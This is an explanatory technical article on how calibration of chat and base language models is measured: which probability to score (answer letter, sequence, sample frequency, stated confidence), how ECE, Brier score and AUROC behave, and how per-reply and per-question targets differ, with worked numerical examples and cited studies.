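# Measuring calibration in chat models: which probability to score and how

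## What calibration is and what a measurement of it consists of

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a predictor is and how often it is right. The standard example is weather forecasting. If a calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Likewise, a calibrated language model should be right on about 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence.

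A forecaster publishes one number, but a language model's confidence can be measured in several ways. The model computes probabilities for individual words, it can write a percentage when a user asks for one, and it can be asked the same question repeatedly to see how often it gives the same answer. These numbers often differ for the same answer, so a model can look well calibrated by one and badly calibrated by another.

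### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(g_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j/\tau)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that the experimenter sets. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, presents the formula as a way to correct overconfident classifiers after training. The temperature setting of a chat model works by the same arithmetic. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are the model's own. Lower values concentrate them on the leading token, and higher values spread them out. Suppose that only four tokens, the option letters of a quiz question, have scores worth counting:

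| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| B | 1 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| D | −1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

A is the most probable letter in every column, so scoring the most probable letter as the answer gives the same accuracy at all three temperatures. But the confidence in that answer ranges from 0.455 to 0.865. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why "temperature 0" has come to mean always picking the top token.

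Once the model has produced a token, it adds the token to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $n$ tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. Software usually works with the logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability or logprob, because adding logarithms is easier on a computer than multiplying many small numbers. In the table, the logprob of A at temperature 1 is −0.44.

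Nothing in this process forces the probabilities to match real odds. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) gives an example in which somebody draws a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The prompt stops just before the colour. The chance of red is 50.3%, but OpenAI's gpt-4o puts 99.7% of its probability on "red". The model favours the right colour, since red is slightly more likely, but the probability it gives is far too high.

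### Base models and chat models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a quiz question followed by "Answer:", it continues the document, and the token after the colon is the natural place to look for a confidence. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the usual order, which is pretraining on a large mix of data and then post-training aimed at turning the model into an assistant. Many recent models also learn to reason before they reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, to teach its reasoning models to work through a long internal chain of thought before replying.

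The extra training changes the model's parameters, and therefore the probability it assigns to any token. It also changes where the answer appears. A chat model may begin with "The correct option is" or with a page of working, so the option letter comes late in the reply or not at all.

The prompt format also differs between base and chat models. A chat model takes its input in a chat template, which uses special tokens and role labels to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model has not been trained on such a template, and experimenters normally give it plain text. Comparing a base model in plain text with a chat model in its template therefore varies both the training and the format, and any difference in calibration could come from either.

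### The definition

In symbols, a model is calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, illustrates one level of it with ten inputs to which a classifier assigns a top probability of 0.7. If the classifier gets seven of the ten right, it is calibrated at that level, and if it gets only four right, it is not. Full calibration requires the match at every level.

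Calibration applies to groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot show that 0.7 was the proper confidence for it. Calibrated confidence can still be of little use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that reports 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

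Few answers in a real test share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, for example all answers between 0.6 and 0.8. A reliability diagram plots the bins. The horizontal axis shows the average confidence in a bin, the vertical axis shows the share of its answers that were right, and a diagonal line from corner to corner marks perfect calibration. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence: at a confidence of 0.9, say, only 67% of the answers were right. A point above it indicates underconfidence. (Wang's survey has the two sides swapped in its text, an easy slip to make.)

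### Calibration error by hand

The most common summary of such a diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average distance of the bins from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $N$ the number of answers and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, while acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within the bin. Take five answers and bins of width 0.2:

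| Question | Confidence | Verdict | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.8–1.0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | wrong | 0.8–1.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | right | 0.8–1.0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | right | 0.6–0.8 |
| 5 | 0.45 | wrong | 0.4–0.6 |

The top bin holds three of the five answers, with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 2/3. The gap is 0.233, and multiplying it by the bin's share of the answers, 3/5, gives a contribution of 0.14. The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has one correct answer, so its accuracy is 1, its gap is 0.30 and its contribution is 0.06. The bin from 0.4 to 0.6 has one wrong answer, so its accuracy is 0, its gap is 0.45 and its contribution is 0.09. The two lowest bins are empty and add nothing. The sum is 0.14 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.29.

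The formula takes absolute values, so underconfidence in one bin cannot cancel overconfidence in another. This is why the ECE of 0.29 is larger than the 0.17 difference between average confidence (0.77) and accuracy (0.60) over all five answers. The ECE also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, which is a good reason to print the diagram next to it. Five answers are far too few for a real estimate, and even with thousands the result depends on how the analyst draws the bins.

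Two other statistics appear in most studies. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

The Brier score for the five answers is 0.2255. The AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67, because the three right and two wrong answers form six pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in four of them. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all five leaves it at 0.67, while ECE falls from 0.29 to 0.215. The model that reports 0.7 for everything has an ECE of zero but, with ties counted as half, an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. AUROC alone therefore cannot support a claim that one model is "better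 calibrated" than another.

### The inputs

The table of five answers contains everything a measurement needs: questions, an answer to each, a confidence in each answer, and a verdict of right or wrong. The formulas use only the confidence and the verdict, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most current benchmarks already provide both. The verdict comes from the field's usual check, such as an exact match with a reference answer, unit tests for code, or a comparison of final results in mathematics. Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended writing when many different replies would be acceptable, because there is no single target whose probability one could score, and researchers have not settled what "right" should mean.

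The confidence is where studies differ most. There are four main candidates:

- answer-token probability: the probability of the single token, usually an option letter, that states the answer;
- sequence probability: the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer;
- answer frequency: the share of repeated samples in which the model gives the same answer;
- stated confidence: a percentage, or a phrase such as "very likely", that the model writes when asked how sure it is.

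Different measures of a model's confidence in the same answer can vary widely. In an invented example, a chat model is asked a multiple-choice question about the capital of Australia and gives the letter for Canberra a probability of 0.97. Without the options, it replies in a full sentence that has a probability of 0.20, mostly because there are many ways to phrase the answer. Of twenty sampled replies, eighteen name Canberra, so the answer frequency is 0.90. When asked how sure it is, the model writes "95%". If the model is right on 90% of questions like this one and these numbers are typical of them, the model looks grossly underconfident by sequence probability, somewhat overconfident by letter probability, and perfectly calibrated by answer frequency.

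If the whole reply is one token and the temperature is 1, the answer frequency approaches the answer-token probability as the number of samples grows. This no longer holds when the model reasons before it answers. The answer-token probability then depends on the reasoning in that particular reply, which may have nearly determined the answer, while the answer frequency averages over many different lines of reasoning.

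Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense divide the field a little differently. They group token and sequence probabilities together, as the only signals that exist without anyone eliciting or interpreting them, and treat stated confidence separately. They also count behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer, which users read but which has no number attached. Their main point is that good calibration in one signal does not carry over to another, so a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Which signal matters depends on the use. Someone reading a chat window sees only the text, while a program with access to the logprobs can use them to decide which answers to pass on and which to send to a human.

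### What developers report

If two models are each right 90% of the time but only one has low confidence in its mistakes, that one is more useful. Benchmark tables rarely show this difference. For a position paper published in September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases: GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS from OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3 from Google, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. They name OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which documented how training on human feedback affected calibration, as an earlier exception.

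The paper argues that methods for measuring calibration exist but too few people use them. It calls for a calibration score next to every benchmark result, a calibration column on the major leaderboards, and reviewers who treat a missing score as a gap in method. It also wants evaluators to state which signal they tested. The paper contains no new experiments and bases its case on earlier studies. One of its better arguments is that researchers now use language models to grade other models' output, write training data and select examples for labelling, and often rely on the model's confidence without having checked it.

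Newer system cards test something close to calibration. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026, for a later model than any in the review, includes a test of factual knowledge across 41 topics, without web access, in which each response counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The score is the number of correct responses minus the number of incorrect ones, and an abstention scores zero. A model that answers with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, so answering is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above one half. Plain accuracy gives a model no reason to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard training and testing have the same problem because they reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

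The net score improves on that, but it doesn't measure calibration because it records only whether the model answered, not how confident it was. Answers given with 0.55 and 0.99 confidence count the same, so nobody can tell from the grades whether the 0.99 was justified. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

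Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. This means that the model overestimated how new some ideas were in an exercise where it assisted teams of experts. It is a qualitative judgment that involves no probabilities.

Outside evaluators publish calibration figures. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, a post from the company Scale, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the two models on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, and found much lower calibration errors than for earlier models. They used the models' stated confidence, so their results don't show whether the token probabilities were also better calibrated.

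## Choosing what the confidence must predict

A confidence is the probability of some event, so researchers must choose that event before they extract a number. "The model is 90% sure" could mean a 90% probability that the option it picked is correct, that any given option on the list is correct, that the reply it just wrote is correct, or that it would answer the question correctly if asked again. The same model can have a different calibration error for each event.

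### The chosen answer or every option

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model might always give its chosen answer a probability of 0.90 and each of the other three 0.033, but choose correctly on 70% of the questions.

Chosen-answer scoring keeps one confidence per question. Every confidence is 0.90, so all the questions fall in one bin, and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

All-options scoring keeps four confidences per question and checks, for each option, whether it was the correct one. A quarter of the confidences are 0.90, with the same gap of 0.20. The rest are 0.033. The correct answer is among the three rejected options on 30% of the questions, so a rejected option is correct 10% of the time on average, and the gap is 0.067. The ECE is

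$$0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.067 = 0.10$$

Both calculations use the same model. Because the four probabilities sum to 1, an excess of 0.20 on the chosen answer means a total shortfall of 0.20 on the other options. All-options scoring adds the excess and the shortfall, then divides by the number of options, so with $K$ options a model of this kind has an all-options ECE of $2/K$ times its chosen-answer ECE. On a ten-option test the 0.20 would shrink to 0.04, and on a two-option test both designs would give the same ECE.

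That factor cannot be used to convert published figures, because it depends on how the model spreads its remaining probability. Suppose a second model gives its choice 0.70, the runner-up 0.28 and the last two options 0.01 each. It is right 70% of the time, and when it is wrong, the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the other three. Its chosen-answer ECE is zero. Its all-options ECE is 0.25 × 0.18 + 0.50 × 0.09 = 0.09, because its probability is too high for the runner-up and too low for the other two. The two models therefore have almost the same all-options ECE, 0.10 and 0.09, even though the first is badly overconfident in its chosen answers and the second is perfectly calibrated on them. ECE values from the two designs cannot be compared.

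Chosen-answer scoring measures how far a user can trust the answer the model gives. All-options scoring tests whether the probability of each option matches how often that option turns out to be correct. This matters when someone acts on more than the top answer. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) give the example of a physician who cares about the second or third most likely disease in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. They also warn that when there are many classes, most probabilities are tiny and dominate the score, and they suggest leaving out those below a threshold such as 0.01.

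The other two statistics change as well. For the first model:

| Statistic | Chosen answer | All four options |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The AUROC row is the easiest to misread. The model's confidence in its choice never varies, so the AUROC for that confidence should be 0.50. Over all options, AUROC measures how well the probabilities separate correct options from incorrect ones, so it largely reflects accuracy. The Brier score also has a variant that sums the squared errors over the options instead of averaging them, which would give 0.53. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) defines its Brier score as the squared gap between the model's confidence in its prediction and whether that prediction was correct, and explicitly notes that the score doesn't cover the full set of labels.

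Published studies use both designs, sometimes in the same paper. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) plot every option in their calibration charts but compute ECE from the top option only, to match the usual convention. They note that using only the top option makes the ECE larger. Their ECE therefore can't be recovered from the charts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, score all options. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) scores the selected answer on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability.

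Chat-model studies borrow vocabulary from work on image and text classifiers, which has a longer list of definitions. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) distinguishes the top-label calibration error, which concerns the predicted class, from the marginal calibration error, which covers every class. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes top-label calibration as the weakest of the standard notions. A weaker notion constrains the model less, but its error is not necessarily smaller, as the 0.20 and 0.10 above show.

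The strictest notion, canonical calibration, requires the whole list of probabilities to be right. Among all questions where the model gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three options, those options must be correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) notes that this becomes infeasible to verify with as few as four or five classes, because too few questions share the same list. All-options scoring is a compromise that can miss errors. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) has a table of six probability lists for three classes, each with a top probability of 0.6. In one, the model gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 where the true frequencies are 0.0, 0.7 and 0.3. If the six lists are equally common, the errors across them cancel exactly, and both the chosen-answer ECE and the all-options ECE are zero.

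Nixon and colleagues also tested whether computing the error separately for each class before averaging makes a difference. They compared two ways of correcting a classifier's confidences on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One pooled all classes when fitting the correction, and the other fitted each class separately. The pooled method had the lower ordinary ECE (0.015 versus 0.083) but the higher error when it was computed class by class (0.181 versus 0.156). In a quiz the classes are the option letters, so a class-by-class score could reveal that a model overrates "A" and underrates "D".

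Scoring every class doesn't detect uninformative confidence either. As *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out, a classifier that always reports the class proportions gets a classwise ECE of zero. On a four-option test with the correct letters evenly distributed, a model would get that score by giving every option 0.25 on every question.

### One reply or the success rate over many

The model in the example always answered with its top option. Chat models normally sample their replies, and at temperature 1 the same probabilities would produce the top option only 90% of the time. Accuracy would fall from 0.70 to 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.64. More importantly, a model that samples may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so a study must decide whether the confidence refers to one attempt or to all of them.

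Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, give the two targets separate names. Response calibration is the ordinary definition of calibration, applied to the correctness of one reply. Capability calibration compares the confidence with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of right replies if one sampled forever:

$$\mu(x)=P_{\hat y\sim f(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[C(x,\hat y)=1\bigr]$$

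Here $C(x,\hat y)$ is 1 if reply $\hat y$ to question $x$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $f(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's distribution over replies to $x$. Perfect capability calibration means that the confidence $s$ equals $\mu(x)$ on every question.

Response calibration is a property of groups of answers, while capability calibration has to hold for each question. Suppose a model always answers half of a test's questions correctly and answers each of the others correctly in 40% of samples. If it reports a confidence of 0.70 throughout, it has perfect response calibration, because 70% of its replies are right overall. By the capability definition, its confidence is wrong on every question, 0.30 too low on the first half and 0.30 too high on the second.

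The targets differ most on questions the model answers inconsistently, where no single number can be ideal for both. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples and reports 0.60 beforehand. Its squared error is zero against expected accuracy, but against one reply it is 0.16 when the reply is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. Now suppose the model reports its confidence after reading its reply, and says 0.9 for right replies and 0.1 for wrong ones. The error against the reply drops to 0.01, but the error against expected accuracy rises to an average of 0.154.

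For a confidence that depends only on the question, Yang and colleagues prove an exact relation between the two Brier scores:

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Brier}_{\text{response}}\bigr] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

The subtracted term is the variance of the verdicts, which is 0.24 in the example. It doesn't depend on the confidence, so it is the same for every method of estimating confidence on a given model and test. Both targets therefore rank question-level methods in the same order on average, though scores against a single reply are noisier. The choice of target also makes almost no difference to the ECE of a question-level confidence on a large test, because the accuracy in each bin averages out the random variation in individual replies.

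Even on a test of ordinary size, the noise from sampling one reply per question can change which confidence method looks best. Yang and colleagues simulated this for three methods on 21 combinations of model and dataset. In six of the 21, the winner could differ from the one found by scoring against expected accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this happened in 12.3% of simulations on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, in 6.0% on the harder AIME problems, and in fewer than 5% on the other five datasets.

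### Estimating expected accuracy from a finite sample

Nobody can sample forever, so an evaluator draws $k$ replies and uses the share that are right, $\hat\mu$, as an estimate. Its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/k$, and this adds to the Brier score:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-\hat\mu)^2\bigr]=(s-\mu)^2+\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k}$$

Even a perfect confidence would therefore appear to have some error. Yang and colleagues remove this bias by subtracting $\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/(k-1)$ for each question. If a model reports 0.80 and gets 6 of 10 samples right, the raw squared error is 0.04, the correction is 0.24/9 = 0.027, and the corrected error is 0.013. With 60 of 100 right, the correction is only 0.0024. The corrected value for a single question can be negative, since the method is unbiased only on average. The formula needs at least two samples, because the variance can't be estimated from one verdict.

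The correction is the same for every confidence method tested on the same replies, so it changes their scores but not their ranking. It matters for comparing studies that use different $k$ and for claims about the absolute size of the error.

Yang and colleagues used 100 samples per question. When the true rate is 0.5, the estimate for a single question has a wide 95% margin of error, about ±0.10, but much of this noise averages out over a dataset. They repeated the analysis with subsets of 200 samples and found that, in most cases, both the Brier scores and the ranking of the methods had stabilized by 100 samples.

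### How well models predict their own success rate

The main experiment covers three open-weight chat models and seven datasets. The methods include a stated confidence given before answering, the probability of "Yes" when asked whether the model can answer the question, and a linear probe, which is a simple formula trained to read the success rate from the model's internal activations. Yang and colleagues tested answer frequency separately because it costs many full replies. These are the Brier scores against expected accuracy on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions (lower is better):

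| Method | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number from 0 to 1 | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Linear probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Answer frequency, 20 samples | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.141 |

A random number is a very weak baseline. Reporting 0.5 every time would improve on it by 1/12, giving scores of about 0.19 for Olmo and 0.20 for Qwen. Both models' stated confidence scores worse than that. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence is clearly informative, and it is usually the best of the low-compute methods across the seven datasets.

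The probe does well on questions like those it was trained on but can fail badly on others. A probe trained on gpt-oss-20b's success at school mathematics had a Brier score of 0.863 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions of which the model answers about 4% correctly. Answer frequency measures agreement, not correctness, so if a model keeps returning the same wrong answer, more samples won't reveal the error. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the Brier score worsened from 0.127 with 5 samples to 0.141 with 20.

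Yang and colleagues also tried to predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. For a success rate $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, the probe's mean squared error fell from 0.047 at $k=1$ to 0.013 at $k=64$. They compared the probe with a "perfect" response-calibrated confidence, which is 1 if one sampled reply was right and 0 if it was wrong. Its error rose from 0.054 to 0.154 over the same range.

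The comparison somewhat favors the probe. Putting 0 or 1 into the formula returns the same value for every $k$, so the response-based prediction could not change with more attempts. The comparison does show that a verdict on one reply is a poor substitute for a success rate, but a response-calibrated confidence in the ordinary sense need not be 0 or 1. On AIME with the same model, the probe did worse than the response-based prediction at 1, 4 and 16 samples, and better only at 64.

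### Which target suits which use

Kadavath and colleagues drew this distinction in 2022 under different names. They used P(True) for the probability that a specific sampled answer is correct, and P(IK), for "I know", for the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when sampled at temperature 1. They used the share of correct samples as the ground truth for P(IK). Yang and colleagues call their yes-or-no method P(True) but show the model only the question, so what they measure is closer to Kadavath's P(IK). *Position* (2026) calls a similar idea question-conditioned calibration and proposes scoring it against repeated samples.

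When a system must decide whether to show an existing reply, the confidence should predict whether that reply is correct. A success rate of 0.60 on the question is of little use if the reply contains a visible arithmetic error. Deciding whether to attempt the question at all is a different kind of abstention, which is why *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that process audio, links it to capability calibration.

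Routing also calls for expected accuracy. A router sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, and it saves little if the cheap model has to write a full reply before the router can decide. Expected accuracy is also the right target when dividing a fixed number of samples among questions. If a question with success rate $p$ has already been allocated $k$ samples, one more adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the expected number of questions solved, so the next sample should go to the question where that gain is largest.

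Reasoning models can report both quantities in one reply. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state one confidence before thinking and another after answering. They rewarded the first for matching the success rate over sampled replies and the second for matching whether the reply it followed was correct. Swapping the two targets raised the second confidence's ECE in their 30-billion-parameter model from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.111 to 0.256 on TriviaQA.

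On mathematics like its training data, the swapped version of the 7-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower ECE, 0.024 against 0.028. The larger model's result also needs some caution, because its normal training began with a 100-step warm-up, while the swapped run's warm-up is described as 400 steps. Still, the swap raised ECE for both model sizes on all three question sets outside the training domain.

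Expected accuracy is the natural target for research on the model's distribution itself, but it depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. When Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature of gpt-oss-20b from 1.0 to 0.25, its average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, barely changed, from 95.8% to 95.7%. But the rank correlation between the questions' success rates at the two temperatures was only 0.64, so which questions were hardest for the model changed with the temperature.

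## Reading the probability of the answer letter

On a multiple-choice test, one pass through the model gives the probability of every option letter. Such tests are popular for studying token probabilities because the experimenter doesn't have to sample replies or interpret free text. But the measured confidence depends on where in the text the experimenter reads the probabilities, which tokens count as an "A", and how the experimenter handles the probability of tokens that don't count as any option letter.

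### The procedure

1. Write a prompt with the question, the options and their letters, usually ending in a cue such as "Answer:".
2. Fix the position where the letter is due. For a base model this is the token after the cue. For a chat model it is the first token of the reply, unless the experimenter writes the start of the reply and reads the token after that.
3. Collect the probability of every token that spells each letter at that position.
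4. Take the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.
5. Use that letter's probability as the confidence, either as it stands or divided by the total for all the letters.

The experimenter chooses whether to list the answer options in the prompt. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) contrasts listing them with a cloze format, in which the prompt leaves out the options and the experimenter scores the full text of each answer.

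Step 3 has to account for two tokens in many vocabularies, one for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front. The model produces only one token at a position, so the letter's probability is the sum of the two. If "A" has probability 0.33 and " A" has 0.03, the letter has 0.36. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) instead takes the larger of the two probabilities, for whole words in Qwen3-8B. The two rules give nearly the same result when one variant is much more likely than the other.

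The options must also begin with different tokens. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt from G-Eval, a method that has a language model rate texts. The prompt ends in a colon with no space after it, and the five ratings had a total probability of only 0.00001 on one Qwen3 model. Putting a space before each rating raised the total to 0.994, but all five ratings then began with the same space token, so the first token did not distinguish them.

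### Raw and normalised confidence

Suppose a chat model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply:

| First token | Probability | Divided by the letter total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| "Sure" and other openings | 0.60 | – |

The probabilities of the four letters sum to 0.40. The raw confidence is 0.36, the probability that the reply begins with A. The normalised confidence is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90, the probability that the reply begins with A given that it begins with one of the four letters.

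The probability that the model ends up choosing A also depends on what it writes after "Sure", so it may differ from both the raw and the normalised figures. If the model chose A in half of the replies that start with "Sure", it would choose A in 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 66% of all replies. The normalised figure matches the overall rate only if the model picks A equally often whether its reply starts with a letter or with "Sure".

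If every question on a test looked like this one and the top letter were right 90% of the time, the ECE would be 0.54 with raw confidence and zero with normalised confidence. Raw confidence can never exceed the letter total, so a model that rarely opens with a letter looks underconfident regardless of its accuracy. Normalised confidence in the top letter is always at least 0.25 with four options and 0.50 with two.

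Normalising can also change how answers rank by confidence, which can change the AUROC. On another question, the top letter might have a probability of 0.50 out of a total of 0.95 across the answer letters, which normalises to 0.53. This answer ranks above the one in the table by raw confidence but below it by normalised confidence.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) calculated ECE from both raw and normalised probabilities in the same runs. It tested five small chat models on five datasets with five prompt versions each, using 500 questions for each of the 125 combinations. The two ECE values differed by 0.149 on average and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B-Instruct on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. With one prompt version, its ECE was 0.891 raw and 0.066 normalised.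 An ECE of 0.891 from underconfidence means the model was right at least 89% of the time but gave its answers an average probability of 0.11 or less.

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend that researchers state which version they used, prefer the normalised one for comparisons, and show how much the other would change the result. One argument for raw probability is that a model that is unsure of everything might put less total probability on the options. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) started from that hypothesis but found that the total depended more on whether the model had understood the task. Normalising considerably improved the calibration plots for one of its base models, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

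### Separating the answer from the format

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, put this arithmetic in a general form. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a reply and $F$ the reply's format, such as "begins with the option letter" or "begins with a sentence". The probability of the reply is a sum over all formats $F'$ that the model might use:

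$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{F'} p(y \mid x, F')\, p(F' \mid x)$$

He and colleagues assume that each reply has exactly one format. A reply with format $F$ then has zero probability under every other format, so only one term of the sum remains:

$$p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{p(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer}} \times \underbrace{p(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}}$$

The format term is the total probability of all replies in that format:

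$$p(F \mid x) = \sum_{y' \in F} p(y' \mid x)$$

In the example, the probability that the reply begins with an option letter is 0.40. Given that it does, the probability of the answer letter is 0.90. Normalised confidence is therefore 0.90, and raw confidence is 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. He et al. call the uncertainty about which letter is chosen "answer uncertainty" and the uncertainty about whether the reply begins with a letter "format uncertainty".

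The assumption fails when the model uses a letter token for something other than naming its answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example "A possible answer could be C", which starts with the token for A but chooses C. The first token alone doesn't show how much of the 0.36 in the table comes from such sentences. If they accounted for 0.06, the total for real letter answers would be 0.34 and A's share would be 0.30/0.34 = 0.88.

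### Prompts with and without examples

The split explains an older finding about base models. He and colleagues tested Llama and Llama 2 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and chat models built on them (Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat), on seven tasks. The prompts contained either no solved examples (zero-shot) or normally five (few-shot). They measured confidence as the answer letter's raw probability over the whole vocabulary.

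On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the base models put little total probability on the answer letters when the prompt had no examples, so they looked underconfident and had a high ECE. With five examples, the total rose and the ECE fell sharply. Much of the change was in how the models began their replies, but without the total, the lower ECE could be mistaken for evidence that the examples had made the models better at judging what they knew.

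A second format ended the prompt with "Answer: (", which already committed the model to giving a letter. With this format, the difference in ECE between zero-shot and few-shot prompts was much smaller. Adding examples raised the probability of the parenthesis itself, much as it had raised the total probability of the letters in the first format.

The chat models were overconfident with and without examples, and their average ECE was higher than that of the corresponding base models at every size. Examples changed how the chat models opened their replies but barely affected their calibration. Using raw probabilities cannot explain the overconfidence, because normalising them would have made it worse. Normalising can only raise the confidence, and it leaves the chosen letter and the accuracy unchanged.

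He and colleagues also tried to change the two terms separately. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama on an easy artificial task, picking the option that contained a given word. When the training rewarded only the format, the model's ECE and confidence on MMLU stayed close to those of the base model with examples. When it rewarded the choice of letter, the model became overconfident on MMLU, even though the task involved almost none of the knowledge MMLU tests. This supports treating the terms as separate, but He and colleagues consider it only a proof of concept, since nobody knows how to separate them in ordinary training on open-ended conversations.

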